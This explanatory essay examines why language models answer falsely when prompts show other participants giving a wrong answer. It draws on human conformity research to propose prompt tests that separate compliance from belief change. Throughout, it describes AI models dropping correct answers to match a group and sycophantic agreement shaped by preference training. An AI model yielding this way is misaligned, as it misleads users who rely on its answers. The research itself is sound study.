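# Public Conformity and Private Belief as a Way to Explain Context-Induced Falsehoods in Language Models

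## False answers that come from context, and the ways of explaining them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer a question correctly on its own but falsely when other text is added to the prompt. Such a false answer is called a context-induced falsehood. For example, a model asked only whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space will normally answer that it cannot, which is correct because sound is a vibration of matter and a vacuum contains no matter. But if the prompt describes an experiment in which Participants 1 to 7 all answer that it can, the model, as Participant 8, may agree with them.

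The case combines elements of two papers. The question is one of the basic science questions used in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The row of numbered participants comes from *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which gives an example about the oldest college in Cambridge. The model correctly answered Peterhouse when asked alone, but switched to King's College after the other participants gave that answer.

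Newer models still shift towards a group's answer. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, gave six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sentences with a missing word and told them which word invented participants had chosen. All six models shifted. With ten participants, the group's word gained an average of 49 percentage points if the model already produced it fairly often without the group, and nothing if its meaning was quite different from that of the model's most frequent word. These shifts are not falsehoods, because a missing word has no single right answer. But they suggest that a current model might keep its answer on a matter as settled as sound in a vacuum, and that the risk is greatest where the model's answers already varied.

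There are at least four ways to read the false answer about sound. The model may be going along with the others while it still represents the fact that sound needs a medium, which is public compliance. It may have taken seven matching answers as good evidence and changed its view, which is private acceptance. It may be giving the answer that suits a role, perhaps that of an agreeable group member, which is role adoption. Or it may have no stance on the question and be copying a pattern, since the same word has followed the same question seven times. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model, because removing the audience should be enough to make a compliant model answer truthfully but would not help if the model had accepted the falsehood.

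### Two kinds of influence

Most of this research goes back to a line-matching task that the psychologist Solomon Asch devised. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) put one student in a room with others, usually seven to nine, who were secretly following his instructions. Everyone took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, an obvious error of between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Students who judged the lines alone were right more than 99 percent of the time.

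Asch thought that saying a subject had "conformed" by repeating the majority's answer explained very little. He called it "a restatement, in the guise of an explanation" of what the observer had seen. In 1955, the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard offered a more specific explanation in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. They argued that earlier experimenters had lumped together two kinds of influence. Normative influence is pressure to agree that comes from other people's expectations, approval or disapproval. Informational influence occurs when a person treats other people's answers as evidence about the facts.

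Asch's subject was under both normative and informational influence. He might have feared ridicule, and he also knew that several people had looked at the same lines and agreed. Informational influence can also occur without normative influence, as Deutsch and Gerard illustrated with a case that involves no other people. Someone judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion, then learns that a measuring instrument that has always been reliable gives the opposite answer. The person may well have second thoughts, even though there is no one whose approval they could be seeking.

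Normative and informational influence are causes of a person's move towards the group. Knowing which one applied doesn't tell us what that person now thinks. Compliance and acceptance are outcomes. A compliant subject says "line 2" aloud but still sees that line 3 is the match. A subject who has accepted the majority's judgment thinks the match is line 2 and would write that down even when alone.

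Psychologists usually hold that normative influence leads to compliance and informational influence leads to acceptance. The open textbook chapter *Chapter 6. Influencing and Conforming* gives private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. This makes sense because evidence can change people's minds, while a group's disapproval gives them no reason to think the group is right.

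But the pairing is only a tendency. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) describes people who outwardly adopt a group's norms because they want to belong, and who gradually come to believe in them. For example, a new employee might praise the firm's methods to fit in and a year later sincerely consider them the best in the business. In this case, normative influence led to acceptance. So showing that social pressure produced an answer does not show that the speaker privately disagrees with it.

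The gap matters in work on language models too, where authors also use the labels differently. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, looked for normative influence by changing whether a model's vote would be public. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou used "normative" for a model's shift towards an answer it had never produced alone, and "informational" for shifts towards answers it already favoured. They used the terms as labels for their two settings and did not claim that a model experiences social pressure. Bito and colleagues' definition is closer to the original because it depends on what the others can see. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's would also cover a model that adopted an unfamiliar answer because it took five people's agreement as good evidence.

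### Kelman's three processes

Kelman came to think that two outcomes were too few. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) later recalled the cases that had bothered him, including ideological conversion, "brainwashing" and psychotherapy. People in these situations changed their underlying beliefs rather than just paying lip service. Yet the new beliefs were never fully integrated with the person's other values, and they needed continual outside support. These cases led him to propose three processes in *Compliance, identification, and internalization* (Kelman, 1958), each with its own condition for when the new response appears.

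A person complies when they accept influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. They show the resulting response when the person or group influencing them can observe it, directly or indirectly.

In identification, a person accepts influence to maintain a relationship that is part of their self-image. They may be fulfilling their own side of it, as a patient does with a therapist, or modelling themselves on the other person. They respond this way whether or not anyone is watching, but only when the relationship and the role that goes with it are on their mind.

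A person internalizes a new idea when it fits their own values, typically because it came from a credible source. The idea then no longer depends on the source, and it tends to appear whenever those values are relevant to the question.

Kelman's original experiment tested these conditions. Black college freshmen in the United States listened to one of four taped interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker came across as having control over things the students needed, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. The students then gave their opinions on three questionnaires. They answered one with the speaker on their minds and able to see their answers, another with the speaker on their minds but unable to see them, and the third with neither condition in place. Kelman reported that the powerful speaker's effect depended on whether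 the speaker could see the answers, the attractive speaker's on whether the speaker was on the students' minds, and the credible speaker's on neither.

The design distinguished the processes by collecting the same opinion under different conditions, so nobody had to ask the students why they agreed. That makes it a natural template for studying a language model, although the parallel has a limit because of how models work.

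### What a conversation can and cannot change in a model

A model's behaviour depends on its weights and its context. Training sets the weights, which are often many billions of numbers, and they stay fixed during a conversation. The context is all the text the model works from: the instructions, the user's question, the seven participants' answers, and whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the context to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In doing so, it produces long lists of numbers at each of its layers, called internal states, which change with the context, unlike the weights. Researchers with access to these states can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from them, such as whether a statement is true or false.

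The same weights therefore produce both "no" and "yes" to the question about sound. The seven participants have not overwritten anything the model learned in training, so in a new session without the earlier conversation it should answer correctly again, whichever of the four readings is right. One of Asch's students could stay convinced after leaving the room, but a model's private acceptance can last only as long as the text that caused it remains in the context. This makes a truly private test harder to design.

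Training can also make a model more likely to agree. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. Many then ask people to compare possible answers, and train the model further to give the kind they prefer more often. If raters like answers that agree with them, this process rewards agreement along with accuracy. Zhu and colleagues cite studies by Perez and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues in which models trained on human preferences gave answers that appealed to evaluators whether or not the answers were correct. This tendency is usually called sycophancy.

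Sycophancy probably does not fully explain the vacuum case. Zhu and colleagues compared four small open models with their versions before instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuning lowered conformity in all four, though only slightly in two. If training to please people were the main cause, tuning should have raised conformity. The untuned models' conformity fits better with copying, or with a pattern learned from ordinary text, where people who answer one after another often agree.

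### A working sense of belief

Asking whether a model has accepted a falsehood assumes that it has something like a belief that could change. As a working definition, a belief is a state that guides a model's answers and actions across many questions. If a model believes that sound cannot cross a vacuum, that belief should affect more than one reply. It should also affect how the model explains why astronauts carry radios, or what it says about a film in which spaceships roar past the camera.

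Researchers already measure beliefs in roughly this way. *Believe It or Not* (2025) studied false facts that experimenters had planted in models, using measures that included the models' behaviour and their internal states. To measure the internal states, the researchers used a probe to test whether a planted falsehood more closely resembled statements the model treats as true or those it treats as false.

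Whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed. Lampinen and colleagues put the word in quotation marks and cite Levinstein and Herrmann on how probes can fail to identify such states. The working sense does not address that dispute, but it still requires more than a single sentence of agreement or denial to establish a belief.

### What each reading predicts

If the seven wrong answers stay in the context and a researcher keeps asking, the readings predict different results, at least in their pure forms.

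| Reading | Can sound cross a vacuum? (the others will never see the answer) | Do two astronauts outside a station need radios to talk? | Siren or lamp as an alarm on the outer hull? | Can sound cross a vacuum? (the exercise is over) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public compliance | No | Yes | Lamp | No |
| Private acceptance | Yes | No | Siren | Yes |
| Role adoption | Yes | No, if the part extends that far | Siren, while the part lasts | No |
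| Copying | Yes | Yes | Lamp | Depends on how far the new text breaks the pattern |

The question about radios is designed to distinguish copying from acceptance. A model that merely repeats "yes" will get it right by accident, while a model that has accepted the falsehood should say "no". If the falsehood also implied "yes" to this follow-up, both models would give the same answer.

Compliance and copying are easy to confuse because under both, the falsehood stays confined to one answer. Only compliance should produce an audience effect, meaning that the model answers differently when others will see its reply than when it has been told, in a confidential channel, that they never will. Copying should not depend on the audience, because a pattern of seven identical answers is just as long in the confidential channel. However, a speaker who wants to keep up appearances may tell further falsehoods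 to stay consistent, so the follow-up questions are most informative when the model answers them in confidence as well.

Role adoption is hard to tell from acceptance for a different reason. It resembles Kelman's identification in that the response does not depend on being watched and fades when the role does. But Kelman's patient comes to hold the therapist's view, at least while the relationship is on the patient's mind, whereas an actor who plays a flat-earther does not come to believe the earth is flat. The working sense of belief blurs this difference in a model, because a role can guide the model's answers and actions across many questions while it lasts. Lampinen and colleagues found that a model's internal states can shift over a conversation in a way they consider consistent with playing a role that the conversation cues. A useful test is to end the role but keep the seven answers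 in the context. If the model had accepted those answers as evidence, they should still persuade it after the role ends.

Serious evidence supports copying as an explanation. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, took multiple-choice questions that six small open models had answered correctly, showed each model six lines asserting the same wrong answer, and asked again. The lines took the form "The answer is B" and were not attributed to any person or group. The models changed 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with only 10.3 percent when they were simply asked to double-check. Attributing the lines to "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the figure to 57.4 percent, and presenting them as the view of a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4 percent.

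For these models, then, most of the effect occurs without a visible group to please or a relationship to maintain, which counts against compliance and role adoption as the main explanations. Copying is not the only remaining explanation. The effect was almost as large (65.9 percent) when each line had different wording, so the models were not just repeating a string of characters. In a smaller test with two of the models, describing the six lines as coming from an "unrelated random string" cut the rate of wrong revisions from 97 to 52 percent, but that description should make no difference to a model that only copies. Hu and Qu suggest that the models treat a repeated answer as evidence and give it more or less weight depending on where it seems to come from. This is informational influence, and it points towards acceptance. Still, the rate of wrong revisions was 52 percent even when the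 lines were described as random, so copying may well explain some of the effect.

The models had at most nine billion parameters, so the proportions may be quite different in the much larger systems in everyday use. Hu and Qu also found that the models' justifications for their new answers usually appealed to the subject matter of the question and seldom mentioned the inserted lines. For example, a model that now answers that sound crosses a vacuum may well offer some physics in support without mentioning the seven participants.

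## Human experiments that separate public answers from private belief

People, like models, often don't mention the group when they explain why they agreed with it. Psychologists have therefore also changed the conditions in which people answer, by hiding the answers from the group, giving the subject an ally, paying for accuracy or asking the question again days later. If a person's answer changes once the audience is gone, they may never have believed the first one. But many of these changes affect both how others might react and what the subject has reason to believe.

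### Speaking aloud and writing it down

Asch's main experiment had 123 subjects, all male students at three colleges. On the critical trials, in which the majority named a wrong line, 36.8 percent of the subjects' answers were wrong, compared with less than 1 percent when students judged alone. Twenty-nine subjects (24 percent) never yielded, while six followed the majority on all twelve critical trials. More than half of those who yielded had made their first error by the second critical trial.

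Later experiments have produced similar figures. For *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment at the University of Bern in 2021 and found an error rate of 33 percent. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, which pooled 133 experiments from 17 countries. The average error rate was 25 percent across the 44 close replications, and conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s.

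All of these are rates of public error. Franzen and Mader recorded only what people in the Bern study said aloud about the lines, and their questionnaire afterwards covered personality and intelligence, so the study could not show who knew the right answer. FORRT's *Conformity*, a chapter from an organisation that promotes reproducible research, nevertheless describes the study as showing that people conform even when they know the answer is wrong.

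Asch tried to find out how much the public announcement mattered. He arranged for 14 other students to arrive late, one per session. The experimenter told each student that he was too late to answer aloud, but invited him to sit down and write his answers. The student still heard nearly everyone else's answer before his turn. Errors fell to 12.5 percent. Five of the 14 students made none, and nobody made more than six. When the majority chose the worst of the three lines, none of the students followed it.

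At face value, about two-thirds of the errors depended on having to speak in front of the group, which suggests public compliance. Some of the remaining third may also have been compliance rather than private acceptance, because the written answers were not completely private. All but one of the students assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's. They said this had not affected them, but Asch gave that little weight because his subjects tended to credit themselves with independence that really came from their circumstances. The sample was also too small for Asch to establish the difference from the main experiment statistically, though he thought it was clear from the data.

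### What the subjects said afterwards

Asch and his colleagues interviewed each subject immediately after the session, both before and after revealing the trick. The subjects who had yielded gave three distinct kinds of account.

A very few subjects insisted that every line they chose had looked right to them. Asch thought they had probably tried to see what the majority saw, become confused, and adopted its answer without realising it. He doubted that the lines had really looked different to them.

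A larger number described altered judgment. They saw the lines correctly but concluded that their eyes must be at fault. One, who yielded ten times, had poor coordination and expected to do badly in physical tests. His own choice often still looked best to him, but he assumed the others were right. Another reported, "Visually sure I was right, judged that I certainly was wrong." This counts as private acceptance even though the lines looked the same as before. Similarly, someone can see a stick as bent where it enters the water and still believe it is straight.

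Others complied knowingly. One man who yielded eight times said that the majority's answers still looked wrong to him and that he mainly wanted to blend into the group. He found it harder to agree than to disagree.

Some subjects who hardly ever yielded said in interviews that they thought the majority was probably right. They reported what they saw because they believed the experiment required it. An 18-year-old who had yielded only once said of his judgments, "I'd say I was wrong, but I answered as I saw." So neither a correct nor an incorrect public answer proves that the speaker believes it.

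One interview question came close to measuring belief. Asch asked 94 subjects whether they had felt, when they disagreed with the group, that a ruler would prove them right. Of those who never yielded, 87 percent had, compared with 41 percent of those who yielded eight to eleven times. Many of the subjects who yielded most often therefore seem to have doubted even their correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they knew the truth all along and were hiding it.

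However, the subjects had reasons to distort their accounts. Fifty-eight of them estimated how often they had answered against their own first choice. Those who had never yielded were almost completely accurate, but nearly everyone else underestimated, and some who had followed the majority ten or twelve times remembered only one or two occasions. If people are embarrassed to have given in, "I thought they were right" is a more comfortable explanation than "I was afraid of looking odd." Asch also found that many subjects had mixed motives and did not fit any one group, and he did not count how many belonged to each. The interviews are good evidence that both acceptance and compliance occurred, but not of how common each was.

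### Partitions, a prize and an erasable pad

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two influences by experiment. Their 101 students each judged 36 sets of lines, half with the lines in view and half from memory a few seconds after the experimenter removed them. A majority of three gave wrong answers on 24 of the sets. Deutsch and Gerard divided the students among eight conditions of 11 to 15 people each.

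In the face-to-face condition, three accomplices gave their answers aloud, as in Asch's experiment. In the anonymous condition, four real subjects sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons. Each was told they were Subject 3 and saw lights that supposedly showed the choices of Subjects 1, 2 and 4, but a hidden assistant controlled the lights. The table gives the average number of errors in the majority's direction, out of a possible 24.

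| What the subject did before hearing the others | Face to face | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote an answer on an erasable pad | – | 3.90 |
| Wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet and later threw it away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote an answer on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Wrote nothing, and the group was competing for a prize | – | 12.47 |

When subjects did not write down an answer, anonymity lowered the error rate from about 30 percent to 25 percent. The anonymous subjects still made far more errors than people do alone, so Deutsch and Gerard concluded that they had treated the other answers as information about the lines.

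This result fits poorly with the common view that Asch's subjects merely complied. If people had agreed only to avoid ridicule, hiding their identity should have removed most of the errors. But the condition was less anonymous than intended. Questionnaires showed that many subjects had not realised that the others could not identify their answers. For them, the partition only hid the others' facial reactions. Deutsch and Gerard thought that explaining the anonymity more clearly would have lowered the errors further.

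Even subjects who did understand believed that each button they pressed lit a bulb on everyone else's panel, so the group would see a dissenting answer without knowing who had given it. Asch's late arrivals wrote their answers on paper that the group never saw, which may be one reason why privacy made so much more difference in his experiment. Another may be that his majorities were larger and sometimes included the subject's friends, while Deutsch and Gerard used three strangers, so there was probably less social pressure for the partitions to remove.

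The figure of 5.92 is therefore best read as an upper limit on the error that informational influence caused in this condition. It shows that the claim "they merely complied" goes beyond the evidence, but not that four-fifths of the errors in Asch's own experiment were sincere.

The prize condition had the largest effect. Deutsch and Gerard told the anonymous subjects that they belonged to one of twenty groups, and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.47, just over half of the possible total. Seven of the 15 subjects mentioned, without prompting, that they had felt an obligation to the other members, while nobody in the ordinary anonymous condition did. Deutsch and Gerard attributed the increase to normative influence, because both sets of subjects got the same information from the lights.

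Another explanation is possible. The prize rewarded accuracy, and every wrong answer counted against the whole group. A subject who already suspected that the majority was right would have had an extra reason to go along with it, since a lone mistake could keep three other people from winning tickets. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed a condition in which people competed individually for the same prize.

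In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, subjects who wrote down their own judgment before they saw or heard the others' made far fewer errors, even if they did not sign the sheet. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that the unsigned sheet still felt public because the writing was permanent. So they had some subjects write on a child's pad that erases when its plastic cover is lifted, and made it very clear that nobody else would ever know what they had written. Errors still fell by about a third, from 5.92 to 3.90.

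The pad should be of little use to someone who is only pretending to agree, because they already know that their own answer is different. But it could help someone who is losing track of their first judgment, and Deutsch and Gerard suggested that it stopped people from misremembering that judgment after learning what the others had chosen. If so, some of the ordinary errors came from real confusion. The pad may also have worked by making people feel dishonest when they contradicted what they had just written. It recorded only what subjects thought before the majority's answers appeared. Nobody asked them for a second private answer afterwards, which would have tested acceptance much more directly.

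Comparing the two halves of the session is less helpful. Subjects made slightly more errors from memory (2.60 out of 12) than with the lines in view (2.20). This could be because people reasonably rely more on others when they are unsure, but Deutsch and Gerard had predicted that uncertainty would also make people give in more easily to social pressure, so the result fits both influences.

### Breaking the majority

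*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes several versions of the line experiment in which one other person broke the majority's unanimity. These versions changed the situation while keeping everyone's answers public.

In the simplest version, this partner always gave the right answer. The subjects then made only a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority. They generally felt warmly towards the partner, but denied that the partner was the reason for their independence.

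A truthful partner provides both company and evidence for the correct answer, so Asch also tried dissenters who were wrong. In one version, the majority chose the worst line and the dissenter chose the line between it and the correct one. Errors fell by about a third, and most of the remaining errors matched the dissenter's milder mistake. In another version, the majority chose the milder mistake and the dissenter chose the worst line, and errors fell to 9 percent. This dissenter gave no support to the correct answer but still enabled most subjects to give it.

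A wrong dissenter makes the subject less conspicuous, so that result looks like strong evidence of normative influence. But the dissenter also weakens the majority as evidence, which gives the subject a reason to trust his own eyes. Suppose a subject thinks that everyone else can see some feature of the lines that he is missing. Seven identical answers fit that theory well. If one of the seven gives a different and obviously wrong answer, the theory looks much weaker, and it seems more likely that people are judging badly.

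In two further versions, subjects lost the partner's support halfway through. In the first, the partner answered correctly for six critical trials and then joined the majority. While the partner answered correctly, 18 of the 27 subjects made no errors. After the switch, errors rose to about the level found with a unanimous majority. In the second, the partner left the room after the sixth trial, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Errors also rose after the partner left, but less sharply.

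The difference suggests that the reason for losing the partner mattered, since the effect should have been much the same either way if subjects had needed only company. A partner who leaves has not taken back the earlier answers, so the subject still knows that someone else saw the lines the same way. If a partner changes sides after six correct answers, that may seem like new evidence that the majority is right. It may also feel like a betrayal, and Asch stressed the specific effect of "desertion."

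The effect of majority size is similarly ambiguous between public conformity and private belief. Subjects made errors 3.6 percent of the time with one opponent, 13.6 percent with two and 31.8 percent with three. Beyond three, the rate changed little, even with 15 opponents. Perhaps three people are enough to make a person feel isolated. Or perhaps additional opponents added little evidence because they might have been repeating the first one's answer, as several subjects in the Asch interviews suspected.

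These versions show how strongly the result depends on unanimity. Because no subject was asked for a private answer, they don't show whether unanimity works by frightening people or by persuading them.

### Making the right answer matter

Raising the reward for correct answers should make compliant people more likely to say the answer they know is right, but it should make persuaded people follow the others even more closely, because they think the others know better.

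Asch had tried a mild version of this without money. He told 11 subjects that he would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show them which of their answers were wrong, and he demonstrated the measurement on the first set of lines. They still made errors 36.7 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate in the main experiment. Subjects who knowingly gave wrong answers may have done so despite the warning because disagreeing would embarrass them immediately and the public check only later. Asch pointed out that the warning also did not resolve the doubts of subjects who had lost confidence in their eyes.

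In *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research* (1996), Baron, Vandello and Brunsman varied the stakes and the difficulty of the task. According to Franzen and Mader's summary, 90 participants took part in two eyewitness tasks, including picking a person out of a line-up, alongside two accomplices who gave the same wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 if their accuracy put them in the top 12 percent. The chance of a reward cut conformity by about half, to 15 percent, on the easy tasks but increased it on the hard ones.

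This result is among the clearest behavioural signs that both influences exist. On the easy tasks, many people could evidently answer correctly when accuracy was rewarded, so at least some of the errors without a reward were probably compliance. On the hard tasks, people who cared more about being right relied more on the others, as we would expect if they treated the others' answers as evidence. A desire for approval does not easily explain why rewarding accuracy would make people agree more.

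These results call for caution because the groups were small, as Franzen and Mader note. A reward may also make people look more carefully. If so, some of the errors on the easy tasks may have come from people who barely glanced at the picture and repeated what the others said, rather than from people hiding what they believed.

Franzen and Mader tested payment on the line task with a larger sample. Each subject sat with five accomplices, who were wrong on six of ten rounds. All the subjects received 20 Swiss francs for taking part, and about half also earned one franc for each correct answer. Paying for correct answers reduced errors by about a quarter, from 33 percent to 25 percent, or from 1.97 to 1.47 wrong answers per person. The remaining errors may have been sincere, or the subjects may have thought it worth more than a franc to avoid disagreeing with five people. A study with several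 levels of payment, including the larger sums that Franzen and Mader suggest trying, could help distinguish these possibilities.

Franzen and Mader also describe an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson that seems to conflict with their own. Its 391 participants answered trivia questions while seeing the most popular answer to each, and they chose the popular answer more often when a correct response was worth more money. Franzen and Mader think their own result casts doubt on such findings. But the two results are compatible if difficulty matters in the way Baron and colleagues found. Most people can see which line matches, whereas someone who doesn't know a piece of trivia is sensible to follow the crowd when a correct answer earns money.

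The Bern subjects also answered five political questions after hearing the accomplices' views. For example, 72 percent said that trade unions should have more power after the accomplices had said yes, compared with 29 percent after they had said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across the five questions. Nobody asked the subjects the same questions again in private, so it is unknown whether their political beliefs changed or only their public answers.

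### Asking again later

People who privately accept a group's answer should keep giving it for at least a while after the group is gone. The most direct test is therefore to ask people again when they are alone.

In his interviews, Asch revealed the trick and then showed the lines again to subjects who had yielded at least six times. All of them now judged correctly. Some were astonished by the answers they had given 15 or 20 minutes earlier, and one could not believe he had chosen the line he did. The retest shows that the subjects' eyesight had not changed, but it cannot show whether they had believed the majority during the experiment, because they had just learned that the majority's answers were fake. A person who had sincerely trusted those answers would also abandon them at that point, especially with the lines in plain view.

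The psychologist Muzafer Sherif had obtained a very different result in the 1930s with a task that had no obvious answer. In a completely dark room, a stationary point of light seems to move, and people disagree about how far. When Sherif's subjects judged the distance together, their estimates converged. When they later judged it alone, they stayed within the range the group had settled on. They no longer had an audience to please, so this looks like acceptance. It is also what we would expect from informational influence, because the subjects had little other evidence to use.

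Edelson and colleagues used a delayed private test in *Following the Crowd* (2011). Their volunteers watched a documentary in small groups and answered questions about it individually a few days later. They then answered again in a brain scanner, where they saw false answers attributed to the others in their group. On questions they had answered correctly and with confidence, the volunteers adopted the false answer nearly 70 percent of the time. A week later, the experimenters told them that the answers they had seen were random and tested them again. Of the false answers they had adopted, the volunteers corrected about 60 percent and repeated about 40 percent.

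The 40 percent are hard to explain as compliance, because there was no group to agree with and the volunteers knew the earlier answers were worthless. Their memories of the film had apparently changed. The other 60 percent are harder to interpret. Some may have complied in the scanner, while others may have believed the false answer until the experimenters discredited it.

A belief may fade even if nobody discredits it. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (2014), Huang, Kendrick and Yu asked participants to rate the attractiveness of faces, told them how a group of their peers had supposedly rated each one, and had them rate the faces again between one day and three months later. The new ratings were closer to the group's for up to three days, but not after a week. The researchers concluded that the participants' private views had changed for a short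 time. If the only retest had been after a week, the participants would have seemed never to have been persuaded. A changed answer that persists in a delayed test can therefore be good evidence of acceptance, but one that fades is weak evidence of compliance.

### Replacing the other person with a computer

Another approach is to keep the information constant and change who provides it. Mahmoodi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Distinct neurocomputational mechanisms support informational and socially normative conformity*. Participants in a brain scanner estimated the position of a target on a screen and then saw a partner's estimate. In some rounds they could revise their own answer, and in others they saw how far the partner moved towards theirs. They believed the partner was a human in one part of the experiment and a computer in another.

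The researchers could then look for two patterns in the revisions. If people treat a partner's estimate as information, they should move further towards it when they are less confident in their own, whether the partner is a human or a computer. If people follow a social norm of reciprocity, they should move further towards a partner who has previously taken their advice, but they have no reason to return the favour to a computer. The participants' behaviour followed both patterns.

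In the brain scans, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain involved in adjusting decisions, tracked informational conformity with both kinds of partner but normative conformity only with humans. When people conformed normatively to humans, this region was also more closely coupled with regions people use to think about other people's minds.

The computer partner makes this comparison cleaner than most of the earlier ones because the researchers could compare how people treated similar advice from two kinds of source. A dissenter or a prize, by contrast, can change the evidence and the social pressure together. But reciprocity is only one kind of normative influence, and it is very different from the fear of looking foolish that Asch's subjects described. The study also separates the causes of a changed answer without showing whether private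 belief changed. Someone who moves an estimate to return a favour might privately keep the original position or come to favour the new one, and researchers cannot tell which from the brain activity.

### Saying it first and believing it later

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) gives evidence that a public answer can change a private belief, not just express or hide it. Students spent an hour on deliberately boring work, such as filling and emptying a tray of spools and turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was really an accomplice, that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, an interviewer who seemed unconnected with the experiment asked the students how enjoyable the tasks had really been, on a scale from −5 to +5.

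Students who had not been asked to lie gave an average rating of −0.45. Those who had lied for $20, a large sum at the time, gave −0.05. Those who had lied for $1 gave +1.35. The analysis included 20 students in each condition.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. A student who found the work dull but told someone it was fun could justify the lie if it earned $20. One dollar was too little to justify it, so the student could relieve the discomfort by deciding that the work was fairly interesting. On this account, the smaller reward for complying produced more private acceptance.

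The psychologist Daryl Bem later proposed that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have done, as an observer would, without any discomfort being involved. A student who remembers praising the tasks for almost nothing may infer that the tasks were quite enjoyable. In both explanations, the belief followed the public statement. The students may instead have only wanted to seem consistent. The separate interviewer made this less likely but did not rule it out, because the students were still telling another person their answers.

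The evidence for this kind of belief change is weaker than its fame suggests. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested a related and widely used procedure with nearly 5,000 people in 39 laboratories. Participants wrote an essay against their own opinion, and the experimenters either stressed that they were free to refuse or gave them little choice. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change among those who felt free, because they had no excuse for what they wrote. Attitude change did not differ significantly between the two groups, but people who had freely written against their own opinion shifted more towards the position they had argued for than people who had written about something neutral. Arguing for a position may therefore change people's views, but perhaps not for the reason Festinger proposed.

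If giving a false answer publicly can lead someone to believe it, the timing of a private test matters. Someone could give a false answer purely to fit in, then sincerely repeat it when questioned alone an hour later. The experimenter would record private acceptance and might wrongly infer that the group's evidence had been persuasive. Asking for a private answer before the public one avoids this problem but makes people less likely to go along with the group, as Deutsch and Gerard found when they had people write down their judgments on the erasable pad first.

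## Which human tests can be turned into prompts

A researcher who wants both a public and a private answer from a person has to ask for one first, and that answer can affect the second. With a language model, the researcher can avoid this by copying the conversation just before the model answers, then telling the model in one copy that the group will see its reply and in the other that the group won't. Neither copy contains the other's answer, so the two answers can't affect each other.

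Other parts of the human experiments are harder to carry over. Asch's subjects sat among people who could laugh at them, whereas a model only reads a description of such people. The table lists a prompt change that could stand in for each human manipulation. It uses the question of whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to which seven participants have wrongly answered "yes".

| Manipulation | What it relies on in people | Change to the prompt | Compliance predicts | Acceptance predicts |
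|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Others can't disapprove of an answer they never see | "The other participants will never see your answer." | Fewer false answers | No change |
| Prior commitment | People remember their own judgment and dislike contradicting it | Ask the model before showing the seven answers, and leave its reply in the context | Little change if the group never saw the first reply | Fewer false answers, if the first reply counts as evidence |
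| A dissenter | An ally gives company and weakens the majority as evidence | Participant 4 answers "no" | Fewer false answers, mainly when the group will see the reply | Fewer false answers, whether or not the group will see the reply |
| Size of the majority | A larger group is harder to oppose and offers more witnesses | List one, three, seven or fifteen participants | More false answers as the group grows, mainly when it will see the reply | More false answers as the group grows, if its members seem independent |
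| Stakes for being right | A reward makes accuracy matter more than approval | "Engineers will use your answer to design an alarm for a spacecraft." | Fewer false answers | No change, or more false answers |
| Stakes for being accepted | People want to stay in the group | "The others will vote on whether you stay in the group." | More false answers | No change |
| Private retest | Pretending is pointless once the audience has gone | After the public answer: "The group has left and will not see this reply." Then repeat the question | The true answer returns | The false answer stays |
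| Delayed retest | Beliefs outlast the situation that produced them | Ask twenty unrelated questions, then repeat the original one privately | The true answer returns | The false answer stays, though it may fade |

Some of these substitutes are poor. For example, Deutsch and Gerard's erasable pad has no real equivalent. If the researcher deletes the model's first reply, the prompt is the same as if nobody had asked, so the model can't remember answering. If the reply stays, it is more like the signed sheet. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, notes that a model's earlier replies become part of its prompt, which pushes it towards consistency. A model that sticks to its first answer may therefore be showing only this tendency.

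Asch's most interesting dissenters gave a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so to include such a dissenter the researcher would have to add a third option, such as "only if the sound is very loud".

The wording of the stakes also needs care. Bito and colleagues told models, "This vote will be used in your performance review." The models were choosing which fruit to display in a room, so there was no right answer for a reviewer to reward. If the question were about sound, the same sentence could encourage either agreement or accuracy. To suggest a lasting relationship, they described the other people as regular teammates the model had worked with before. In the comparison condition, they described them as temporary collaborators it was meeting for the first time. This changed both how well the model supposedly knew its peers and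 whether it would meet them again, and people may reasonably put more trust in the judgment of colleagues they know.

### Splitting the false answers into two parts

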